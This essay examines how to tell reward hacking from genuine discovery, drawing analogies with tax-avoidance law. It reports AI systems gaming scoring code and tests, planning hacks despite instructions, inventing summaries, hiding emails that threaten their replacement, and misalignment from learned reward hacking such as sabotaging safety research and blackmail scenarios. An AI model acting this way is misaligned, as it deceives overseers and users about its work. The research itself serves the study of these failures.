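A surprising result in a simulator can also be real. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program, later called Melvin, that assembled virtual experiments from quantum-optics laboratory equipment and calculated their results. He was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of separate particles are linked. In Krenn's simplified explanation to Dharna and colleagues, two photons are entangled in three dimensions if they can both be red, both be green or both be blue. Krenn gave the program two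 crystals that could each produce such a pair, and assumed the program could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that the program found 21 kinds of entanglement in about 50,000 hours of processor time. All but one were within the expected limit, and the exception had ten dimensions. At this stage, the ten-dimensional result could have been a bug like the robot's glide.

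Krenn and Anton Zeilinger spent several days working out what the program had done. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, the photons all come from either the first crystal or the second, in a superposition of the two possibilities. Their origin gives them an additional way to be entangled. Zou, Wang and Mandel had pioneered the underlying technique in 1991, but Krenn's team didn't know about it and hadn't included it in the program's toolbox.

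The 1991 work is good evidence that the mechanism is physical. Krenn also says that several groups have since observed effects predicted by the theory that grew out of the discovery. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that another of Melvin's designs entangled three photons in three dimensions each when tested in the laboratory. That experiment supports the simulator in general, but not the ten-dimensional result specifically.

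Under an informal definition, the ten-dimensional design could easily count as a hack. Krenn calls nine dimensions "the limit that I imposed", and the program exceeded it in a way nobody intended. Comparing the simulator with reality supports the more sensible conclusion that Krenn's assumption was wrong and the design was a discovery.

The comparison can't show whether a result is useful, though. In a later search for quantum gates, which are basic operations in a quantum computer, Krenn's team deliberately used a test that some designs could pass without being gates, because they had found that people could often adjust a near miss until it worked. A design that fails as a gate may still be what the team needs. The fusion controller, by contrast, held real plasma in a real reactor, so its success wasn't a simulator error. The physicists still rejected it, and the team retrained the controller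 without access to the auxiliary coils.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics can separate discoveries from exploits even when the same system produces both. A cap set is a set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model wrote programs that ranked the points. FunSearch then used each ranking to build a set and checked whether the set was valid. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that this led to the largest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years.

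Novikov also recalls that FunSearch found ways to cheat its scoring code. It sometimes returned complex numbers where the code expected ordinary ones, and it once found the reference answer in the computer's memory and changed it. Anyone can distinguish such tricks from a real cap set by checking whether any three points lie on a line, without knowing what DeepMind wanted.

For a general theorem, researchers can use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that made it accept a tiny "proof" of the theorem. The genuine formal proof that Anthropic had announced was 13 million lines long. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but the rules of logic are enough to show that the short text doesn't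 prove it.

A misstated theorem can mislead people even when the checker works perfectly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. Lean would correctly accept a very short disproof of that statement, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

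In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for an expert to "confirm that we've got the statement correct" before everyone got excited. He hadn't read it carefully but thought there was some issue with the formal statement, which came from DeepMind.

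The problem has an easier and a harder formulation, and Aristotle proved the easier one. It would be odd to call this cheating, since Aristotle proved the statement it was given. The difference between the two formulations may not have been clear even to Erdős. If so, asking what he meant might not settle which one was the real problem, even though the Lean statement is definite. The harder formulation remains open, and mathematicians have to decide which of the two they care about.

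Epoch AI publishes the Lean statement of each problem in its benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, which makes such mismatches easier to find. Anyone can compare these statements with the originals, but doing so requires understanding the original problem. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68. One of his requirements was that a solution should "be of interest to many people in the relevant field", which no proof checker can test.

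### Choosing what to measure

Rules, physics and logic can provide a standard that doesn't depend on intent, but only after someone has chosen which game to play, what to measure or which statement to prove. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. KataGo loses its ring of stones under both human and computer rules, so people can agree that it lost without choosing between them. But in the games that ended with an early pass, the winner depends on which rules are used.

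The Lego arm shows why a factual standard isn't enough by itself. Whether one brick is resting on another is a physical fact that a camera can check. But the height of the red brick's bottom face is also a physical fact, and the arm did raise it. Physics doesn't determine which of the two to reward.

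## Has law drawn the line without asking about intent?

Tax law has a similar problem. A legislature writes rules that determine how much tax people owe, and taxpayers pay advisers to find ways of owing less. Some of those ways are ordinary planning, like paying into a pension, and others exploit the rules. US judges have been trying to separate the two for about ninety years, while skilled and well-paid people look for weaknesses in every test the judges devise.

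A legal test can depend on the taxpayer's purpose in arranging a transaction, which corresponds to the agent's intent, or on the legislature's purpose in writing the rules, which corresponds to the designer's intent. A test that ignores one can still depend on the other.

### A company that lasted a few days

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, and she wanted to sell those shares herself for a profit. If she had taken them directly, she would have paid tax on a dividend. Instead, her company put the shares into a new company, which issued all its stock to her. Within a few days she dissolved the new company, received the 1,000 shares and sold them. These steps matched the definition of a "reorganization" in the Revenue Act of 1928, which meant a smaller tax bill.

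In *Gregory v. Helvering*, the judges agreed that taxpayers may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits. Courts normally ignored a motive to avoid tax, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this rule was irrelevant because the transaction was "outside the plain intent of the statute". Gregory lost because of what the legislature intended, even though the plan followed the Act's terms.

The legislature's intent is hard to separate from the taxpayer's, though. In the lower court's ruling, *Helvering v. Gregory* (2d Cir. 1934), Judge Learned Hand explained that the Act favoured reorganisations because people in business might want to combine or divide their holdings, and doing so didn't yet give them a profit to tax. He took this to presuppose that they were reorganising for reasons connected with running the business. On this reading, the legislature's purpose was partly about the taxpayer's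 purpose.

### A test an accountant could apply

Later courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the U.S. Code in 2010, as section 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two requirements:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
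- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from those effects.

Taxpayers often try to meet these requirements by pointing to a possible profit. Under section 7701(o), a possible profit counts only if the expected pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. Both amounts are measured in present value, and fees are deducted from the profit.

Suppose a company buys an asset for $100 million, pays its advisers $1.2 million, and expects to sell the asset for an amount worth $101 million today. It expects to lose $0.2 million before tax. But the deal produces a $50 million deduction, which saves $10.5 million at the 21 percent corporate rate, so the company expects to gain $10.3 million after tax. The table compares this with two versions in which the asset sells for more.

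| Sale price ($ million) | Profit before tax ($ million) | Tax saving ($ million) | Profit as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101.0 | −0.2 | 10.5 | no profit |
| 101.5 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 3% |
| 105.2 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 38% |

If the deal changes nothing else about the company's position, the first version fails the first requirement. The second almost certainly fails too. The third is harder to judge, because the statute gives no percentage for "substantial". But an accountant could do these calculations without knowing why the company made the deal or why Congress allowed the deduction, so the first requirement doesn't seem to depend on intent, apart from the choice of threshold.

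The second requirement explicitly concerns the taxpayer's intent. Before 2010, some courts required both and others accepted either. The U.S. Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner*, decided in November 2025, shows how judges apply each. A doctor's businesses paid just over $4.5 million in premiums to small insurance companies the doctor had founded, while commercial cover for the same businesses cost roughly $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Much of the money flowed back to the doctor's own insurers, and the businesses kept their commercial policies. The judges held that the arrangement didn't meaningfully change the family's economic position. To judge purpose, they relied on emails about saving income tax and on evidence that the doctor had asked for the highest premiums the tax rules allowed.

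### Reliefs that reward a loss

The accountant's calculation goes wrong when a legislature wants people to do something unprofitable. Suppose a factory loses $2 million before tax by making a cleaner fuel, and Congress gives it a $5 million tax credit for doing so. The factory makes a loss before tax and a gain after it, like the first deal in the table. You can't tell from the figures that one is a policy working as planned and the other a scheme, because the difference lies in why Congress offered the benefit.

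The words "where the doctrine is relevant" address this problem, but Congress didn't define relevance. Section 7701(o) only requires courts to decide it as if the section had never been enacted. In *Patel*, the U.S. Tax Court held that judges must decide relevance separately, before applying the two requirements. It looked at earlier cases and found that courts had applied the doctrine to similar insurance arrangements. The family argued that Congress had encouraged small insurers by taxing them only on investment income. The court replied that this benefit was for insurers, whereas the dispute was about deducting premiums for something that wasn't really insurance.

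The Tenth Circuit took a more direct approach in April 2026, in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a gap in a 2017 tax law, which taxed certain earnings of a foreign subsidiary only if the subsidiary still had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year. Over four days in December 2018, the company reorganised some Belgian businesses to create $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes, then sold its stake to its British parent before the year ended. The earnings were not taxed, but they allowed Liberty Global to treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it.

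Liberty Global admitted that the steps creating the earnings met neither requirement for economic substance, and the government didn't dispute that the company had followed the letter of the law. The remaining question was whether the economic substance doctrine was relevant. Two of the three judges held that it is relevant when a taxpayer uses the rules mechanically to get "a benefit not intended by Congress". The case therefore depended on what Congress intended, much as whether an action that a base policy never takes counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward.

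The question isn't settled. In August, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), but three judges dissented, preferring the approach in *Patel*. In May, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) had argued in a brief for another case that the doctrine isn't relevant when a taxpayer chooses among options the tax code allows.

### Is it abuse to follow the words?

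Judge Allison Eid's dissent from the April ruling gives the textualist reply that a taxpayer who does what the words of a law require has done nothing abusive. Eid accepts that judges must look past labels when a provision uses words such as "loss", "indebtedness" or "owner", so a taxpayer can't deduct a loss that never happened. On this view, Gregory lost because the statute required a reorganisation and none had really taken place. But the date on which a company sells a subsidiary is just a date, and Eid says the government can't treat the same earnings as artificial when the sale is on 28 December and real when it is on 31 December.

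Eid also relies on *Cottage Savings*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court allowed a savings association to deduct losses on a sale it had made to generate them. The sale hardly changed its economic position, but the losses were real. Eid argues that Congress should fix any gap it leaves by mistake, and that judges who look to a law's general purpose give the government a "blank check" against any transaction it dislikes.

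This is a serious argument. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* acknowledges that taxpayers may generally rely on the rules when planning their affairs, even though courts can sometimes deny them a benefit that the literal rules allow. Hundreds of legislators may also vote for the same words for different reasons, so what Congress intended can be much less definite than what it wrote.

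Of these approaches, textualism also comes closest to doing without the designer's intent, but it does so by accepting most exploits. The Lego arm did raise the brick's bottom face, and the boat did hit its targets. A textualist would say that neither was hacking and that the designers should have written a better reward. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it means judging the written reward against itself. Hardly anything could then count as a hack, just as when the true reward is identical to the proxy.

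Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), use the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a rule to defeat its purpose. They argue that precise rules invite this, because planners can see from a precise definition what to design around. Broad principles are harder to design around, but people who have to obey them want certainty, so officials and courts tend to turn the principles back into detailed rules.

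The profit test can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose the company in the table adds a normal business investment to its first deal, with an expected profit of $4 million before tax. The combined profit is $3.8 million, or 36 percent of the tax saving, although the original deal is no better than before. A court could respond by examining the two parts separately. In *Liberty Global*, though, the majority treated the whole project as one transaction, because planners could otherwise protect a scheme by building it out of ordinary steps. Treating everything as one transaction would help the taxpayer in the first case and the government in the second. No fixed rule about where a transaction begins and ends seems able to prevent both tricks, so judges have to ask what the parts accomplish together.

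### Could anyone reasonably call it reasonable?

The UK chose a broad principle. According to HMRC (2020), the UK tax authority, the government asked the barrister Graham Aaronson in 2010 to study whether the country needed a general rule against tax avoidance. His group recommended a rule aimed only at abusive schemes, and Parliament enacted one in the *Finance Act 2013*.

Section 207 of the Act covers arrangements if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of their main purposes. This is a test of purpose, though it doesn't require knowing what the taxpayer actually thought. Arrangements that meet this test count as abusive if the decision to use them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the tax rules involved.

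The repetition matters because an arrangement isn't abusive if some reasonable people would accept it, even if others would reject it. The rule therefore resolves many doubtful cases in the taxpayer's favour, whereas the hackable-pair and base-policy definitions have no category for reasonable disagreement.

Whoever applies the rule must consider all the circumstances, including three that the Act lists: whether the results fit the principles and policy objectives of the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit "shortcomings" in the provisions. An outsider might identify contrived steps by comparing the arrangement with normal business, much as a base policy provides a standard of normal behaviour, though unusual steps may just be a new way of doing business. Identifying a shortcoming in a rule requires some idea of what the rule was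 supposed to achieve.

Section 207 also gives some numerical warning signs. One is a deduction much larger than the taxpayer's real economic loss, such as a £20 million deduction for a £1 million loss. That gap is easy to measure, but Parliament might also create one deliberately, for example by letting companies deduct £150 for every £100 they spend on research. The Act therefore counts a gap as a warning sign only if it is reasonable to assume that this wasn't the "anticipated result" when Parliament passed the provisions. As in the US, the measurement can't identify abuse without a statement about what the legislature expected.

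An arrangement is less likely to be abusive, however, if it follows established practice and HMRC had accepted that practice at the time. This can usually be checked from records without guessing what Parliament expected, but it doesn't help with an arrangement nobody has tried before.

### What carries over to reward functions

The US profit test works as well as it does because taxpayers want something besides a low tax bill. Money is useful whatever the tax rules are, so an accountant can remove the tax effects and see what profit is left. A system trained only on a reward has no second goal like this. Without the reward for height, the Lego arm gains nothing by flipping the brick, and without the score, the boat gains nothing by circling. But AlphaGo also gains nothing from Move 37 without the reward for winning, so all three would fail the test. To get different verdicts, someone has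 to name another measure that matters apart from the reward, such as stacked bricks or finished races, and that measure is again a true reward.

The problem with tax reliefs does apply to reward functions. The Lego arm's designers also rewarded it for reaching the brick, which was no use to them unless the arm then stacked it. Like the cleaner-fuel credit, this rewarded something with little value of its own. A rule against earning reward for otherwise pointless behaviour would therefore forbid reaching the brick as well as flipping it.

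Courts also have the advantage of judging after the event. By the time the Tenth Circuit ruled, Liberty Global's transaction was more than seven years old and its details were in evidence. The judges could cancel the benefit by ignoring the steps that created the earnings. A reward function has to score behaviour during training, often with nobody watching, and the score changes what the system does next. Developers can review behaviour later and correct the reward, but by then the system may have learned the exploit, and withdrawing the reward it received won't undo that learning.

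Judges explain their decisions in public, too. The two opinions in *Liberty Global* show that the judges agree about most of the facts and disagree about when purpose matters. A verifier that returns 1 or 0 doesn't reveal whether it rejected an answer for being wrong or for being in an unexpected format. Evaluators could publish the reasons for their verdicts on difficult cases, as courts do, so that others could apply or challenge that reasoning.

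The parties in a tax case usually have some notice of the rules. Liberty Global's executives knew before they completed the plan that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. In the UK, HMRC (2018) keeps every edition of its guidance online so that taxpayers can find the one in force when they entered an arrangement. The agent steering the boat was given no warning against circling and couldn't have understood one. A language model can read a warning in its prompt, though, so fair notice makes more sense for task gaming than for a flaw in a training reward.

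US law also gives taxpayers a reason to reveal what they have done. As the U.S. Tax Court explains, the penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20 percent of the unpaid tax it caused, rising to 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the relevant facts. An adequate disclosure must give officials enough detail to decide whether to investigate. Developers could similarly penalise a model more for a trick it conceals than for one it reports. This would give them a better chance to examine new behaviour before deciding whether they want more of it.

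## Does intent itself separate creativity from exploitation?

Every test so far has at some point depended on what somebody wanted, so perhaps a definition should refer to intent explicitly. That intent could be the designer's or the agent's, just as the purposes of both the legislature and the taxpayer can matter in tax law.

### Foreseen, wanted or approved

People who say that a designer intended a behaviour may mean that the designer foresaw it, wanted it, or would approve of it on seeing it. The familiar cases and BAITBENCH, the benchmark with planted shortcuts, include behaviours that are intended in one of these senses but not another.

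| Behaviour | Did the designers foresee it? | Did they want it? | Would they approve once they understood it? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm flips the brick | No | No | No | Hack |
| The boat circles for points | No | They wanted points, but only as a sign of racing | No | Hack |
| AlphaGo plays Move 37 | No | They wanted the win and had no view on the move | Yes | Creative |
| An agent uses a shortcut planted in BAITBENCH | Yes | No | No | Hack |

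"Unintended" can't mean "unforeseen", because nobody foresaw Move 37, and under that definition every real discovery would be a hack. A behaviour can also be foreseen and still be a hack. Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts in BAITBENCH and knew how agents would use them, but still counted their use as hacking.

What the designer wanted is a better guide, but whether they wanted a behaviour depends on how we describe it. DeepMind's team wanted AlphaGo to win, so they wanted Move 37 as a winning move, but they had no preference about it as a shoulder hit on the fifth line. OpenAI's team wanted the boat to score highly because they assumed that a high score meant good racing. We can call the circling unwanted only if we count just what they wanted for its own sake. Sometimes the designer has no preference about the behaviour beforehand. The physicists who tested the fusion controller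 may never have thought about whether it should use the auxiliary coils until they saw it do so.

Hypothetical approval deals with this problem, because designers can form an opinion when they see the behaviour. It also classifies the arm, the boat and Move 37 in the usual way. But the approver has to understand what happened, because some Go players at first took Move 37 for a mistake.

People also approve of things they shouldn't. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of simulated coding sessions. In some sessions, the simulated user trusts the coding assistant too much and accepts its work without noticing the hack. Language models asked to find the hacks often excused these ones on the grounds that "the user explicitly accepted this", even though the user had misunderstood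 what they were accepting.

### Why would the designer disapprove?

Even a definition based on informed approval can be circular. Suppose the Lego arm's designers watch a video of the flip and disapprove. If their reason is that the bricks aren't stacked, the test is whether the bricks are stacked, and anyone can check that with a camera without asking the designers. If their reason is that the arm cheated, they have already judged the flip to be a hack, and the definition only repeats that judgement.

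Designers' disapproval alone can't identify a hack, because designers also dislike things that aren't hacks, such as a robot arm that stacks bricks perfectly but makes an unbearable noise. We could exclude the noise by counting only disapproval of how the arm got its score, but that is close to asking designers whether they think it was a hack.

Asking designers whether they want the result is more useful. People can often answer this before they can state a rule, as when they judge whether a conversation is suitably polite, and the answer doesn't presuppose a verdict about hacking. The answers are therefore informative, but together they amount to a true reward that the designers supply case by case, after seeing the behaviour.

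### When developers and users want different things

A definition based on intent also has to specify whose intent counts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if it scores highly and is "unintended by a model's developers or users". The "or" leaves unclear whether an action counts as gaming when only one party objects to it.

In one of their eight test settings, a model sorts a user's emails one at a time, marking each for the user to read or ignore. The third email comes from a colleague, who suggests replacing the user's email assistant with a better one. The user presumably wants to see this, but a company that sells the assistant might prefer that the user didn't. Hiding the email is gaming if one party's objection is enough, but if both parties have to object, the company could make hiding it legitimate just by wanting it hidden.

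Another setting involves a third party, such as a startup that uses a model it didn't develop to answer customers' questions. The startup tells the model to end each conversation with a link for rating it. A model that pursues high ratings could leave out the link when a customer is angry. This would violate the startup's instructions, but some startups might be happy with the better ratings.

In both settings, the researchers measure gaming by comparing two conditions instead of judging single actions. If a model leaves out the link for 30 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20 percent. For the email assistant, the comparison email suggests replacing the user's Slack assistant, which doesn't threaten the model. A model may ignore one email because it actually rated the email unimportant, but if it ignores mainly the emails that threaten its own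 position, the reason is probably different.

This is a clever way to infer a motive from behaviour, although other explanations are possible. For instance, conversations end after the model's tenth message, and an angry customer might use up all ten before the model says goodbye. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that the correct behaviour may be unclear in some of their settings, but they reply that in most settings at least one model rarely games the task. That is good evidence that a model can understand the task as they meant it, but not that every model that gamed the task understood it that way.

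### What the agent knows

The arm, the boat and AlphaGo had no information about what anyone wanted. Defining a hack as something the agent does while knowing that its designers wouldn't want it therefore treats all three alike, so this can't be what people mean by the word in these older cases.

Using intent to separate the two makes more sense for language models, and METR has done so. In one of its tasks, a model may use only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the scoring program didn't detect them. METR left this task out of its results on reward hacking because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule to score better or had forgotten it.

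METR also asked o3 whether its hacks fit the user's intentions. o3 said all ten times that its graphics-chip plan did not, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its hacks did. An answer given afterwards may not reflect what guided the model at the time, so METR also stated its wishes in advance. It added one of four instructions to a task and ran o3 20 times with each. Three of them told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. The fourth presented the task as helping scientists with real research, and o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. These results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what METR wanted.

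Other hacks look more like misunderstandings, or at least like behaviour that clear instructions can prevent. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, models had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty, and they often invented a summary for it. When the prompt told them to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 percent. In a sales setting, models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales, and an explicit instruction not to do so brought the rate close to zero.

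Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in what BAITBENCH agents wrote about their own work. They used a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the agents' comments from the 681 runs that both of their AI judges had classed as reward hacking.

| What the agent's comments showed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| It questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 16.6% |
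| It mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 225 | 33.0% |
| No awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| No usable comments | 6 | 0.9% |

Prasad and colleagues report that 92.4 percent of the runs, the total of the first three rows, showed some awareness. But most of these agents were aware of how their program worked, not that anyone might object to it. An agent that presents copying targets from near-identical rows as an achievement may think it has found a good method. Only the 113 runs in the second row clearly support the stronger claim that agents submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned its method in 34.7 percent of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1 percent.

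Prasad and colleagues also compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule against such shortcuts in its prompt. With the rule, the share of agents questioning their method rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent, while the share presenting the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent. Some agents apparently learned from the prompt that the shortcut was invalid and used it anyway.

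The agent's intent can't replace the designer's. An agent that tries to cheat must believe it is going against someone's rule or wish, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose an agent secretly reuses saved results, believing that its user forbids this, when the user doesn't mind. The agent tried to cheat, which is a good reason to trust it less, but the user got the work they wanted.

### The same hack, with and without permission

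If intent determines whether a behaviour is a hack, permission should matter even when the behaviour stays the same. Researchers have tested something close to this by training language models to cheat, with and without permission, and looking at what else the models learned.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that reward hacking can have this effect. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models in the experiment that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. When the team wrote in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't become more broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation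 prompting.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. The prompt always described two ways to cheat, either making the program exit before any test ran or writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Some models got no further comment on these tricks, while others also got one of two kinds of permission. The first said that the only goal was to pass the grading script and that the task description was merely a guide. The second asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the developers find weaknesses, and called doing so "helpful, aligned behavior".

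They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and two from scenarios in which a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Each training condition had five runs. By the end, the models that learned to hack were doing so nearly 100 percent of the time.

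Models that hacked without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers wanted to study hacking in both conditions, so their real aims were the same and only their stated wishes differed.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after four training runs in which it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that learned to hack without seeing the documents. Some of this misalignment predated the hacking. Even so, the model's stated opinion of hacking poorly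 predicted what it would learn from doing it, which is another reason to be careful with what agents say about their own shortcuts.

These models wrote their own answers during training, so those with permission may have cheated somewhat differently from those without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models on fixed answers. Each programming problem came with one visible test, and the answer passed it by writing the expected value into the code. One model was trained with ordinary requests for a solution, and the other with requests for code that would work only on the visible test. The researchers then gave both models ordinary requests and checked their code with two further tests.

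The model trained on prompts that asked for hacks went on to hack less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four prompts tested, it did better than before training, even though every answer it had learned from was a hack. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code. Prompts with unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

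Their experiment on flattery bears even more directly on whether behaviour alone makes something a hack. They trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praises the user and agrees. Every reply was accurate, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this effect. Training on the same replies could therefore produce a model that confirms correct answers or one that agrees with everyone, depending partly on the prompt.

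A simpler explanation doesn't require the model to understand permission. If a prompt already makes a model cheat, training has less to change, so the model may learn less of a general habit. Consistent with this, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But this explanation is incomplete, because the prompts worked on the main coding model even though none of them made it hack before training. Small changes in wording can also matter. In the flattery experiment, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing only "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

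A prompt may also still bring out the unwanted behaviour. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code using a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back.

One attempt to reproduce the effect of permission failed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained a smaller model, Olmo 7B, with six different prompts, including two that permitted or requested hacking. The model learned to hack with all six, and those two produced the most misalignment in the monitoring and framing scenarios. This is weak evidence against the effect, because they did only one run per prompt and hacking led to misalignment much less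 consistently across their experiments. But it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the training method.

These experiments don't establish how "hack" should be defined. Someone could still define it by behaviour alone and say that a program which exits before its tests run is always a hack. That definition would apply the same label to a trick the developers had forbidden and one they had requested, although models learned different things from the two in most of these experiments. So anyone who wants the label to help predict what a model will do next has a reason to base it on the instructions as well as the behaviour.

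Permission is less helpful for identifying discoveries. The researchers could permit the two coding tricks in the prompts because they already knew about them, but nobody could have given AlphaGo specific permission for Move 37. General permission doesn't separate the cases either, because AlphaGo was free to play any legal move and the boat was free to go anywhere the game allowed.

### Do judges agree?

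People might recognise hacks reliably even if they can't define them. To test this, researchers have two or more judges label the same runs. Simple percentages can be misleading here, because judges who think hacks are rare will agree on most runs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce.

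In BAITBENCH's coin-flip task, Claude Opus 4.6 classed 49 of 420 runs as hacking and GPT-5.4 classed 88, with only 41 runs flagged by both. Two judges who assigned labels at random at these rates would agree about 72 percent of the time, mostly on runs that neither flagged. The real judges agreed 86.4 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about (0.864 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.51, close to the 0.52 that Prasad and colleagues report.

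The table adds figures from TRACE and from *HACKTRACE*, in which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled a large collection of attempts at programming problems.

| Source | Judges | Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Two AI models | Is it a hack? (all tasks) | 93.6% | 0.87 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Two AI models | Is it a hack? (coin-flip task) | 86.4% | 0.52 |
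| Deshpande and colleagues | Three software engineers | Is there a hack? | — | 0.78 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Three software engineers | What type of hack? | — | 0.82 |
| Jiang and colleagues | One person, compared with the dataset's labels | Is it a shortcut? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Jiang and colleagues | One person, compared with the dataset's labels | Which exact category? | 78.5% | — |

Most of these figures are high, but the judges had a lot of help. BAITBENCH's judges had a definition of reward hacking, the name of the shortcut planted in each task and instructions to look for a drop in performance on the hidden data, so they didn't have to work out what the designers wanted. On the coin-flip task they still had to decide how far above 50 percent a score could plausibly get by luck, and they used different thresholds. When people labelled a small set of runs, chosen mainly for their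 difficulty, each AI judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases.

To make the sessions in TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues asked an AI model to act out particular kinds of hack or to produce harmless sessions that resembled them. The engineers accepted about 81 percent of the sessions, and the researchers removed the rest. The engineers rejected sessions more often in subjective categories, such as making code look more or less complex to satisfy a measure. The finished collection therefore contains fewer doubtful cases than the original.

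Agreement also doesn't mean the judges are right. Three of the best AI detectors agreed with one another about as well as the engineers did, with a kappa of 0.81, but when Deshpande and colleagues checked detectors against the human labels, the best one scored only 63 percent.

Jiang and colleagues gave their annotator written guidelines and 305 attempts chosen to cover every category. The annotator disagreed with the existing labels on nine. In five, the annotator didn't consider edits to a test file to be shortcuts. Two were borderline cases of code that treats a visible input specially. In the other two, the program always printed the same output, which the original AI judge had taken for cheating, but that output was the correct answer for every possible input.

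Most disagreements over the exact category concerned which kind of shortcut an attempt used, so they matter less for whether it was a hack. The larger limitation is that all three collections consist mainly of tricks researchers already knew how to describe, and none was designed to include strategies like Move 37.
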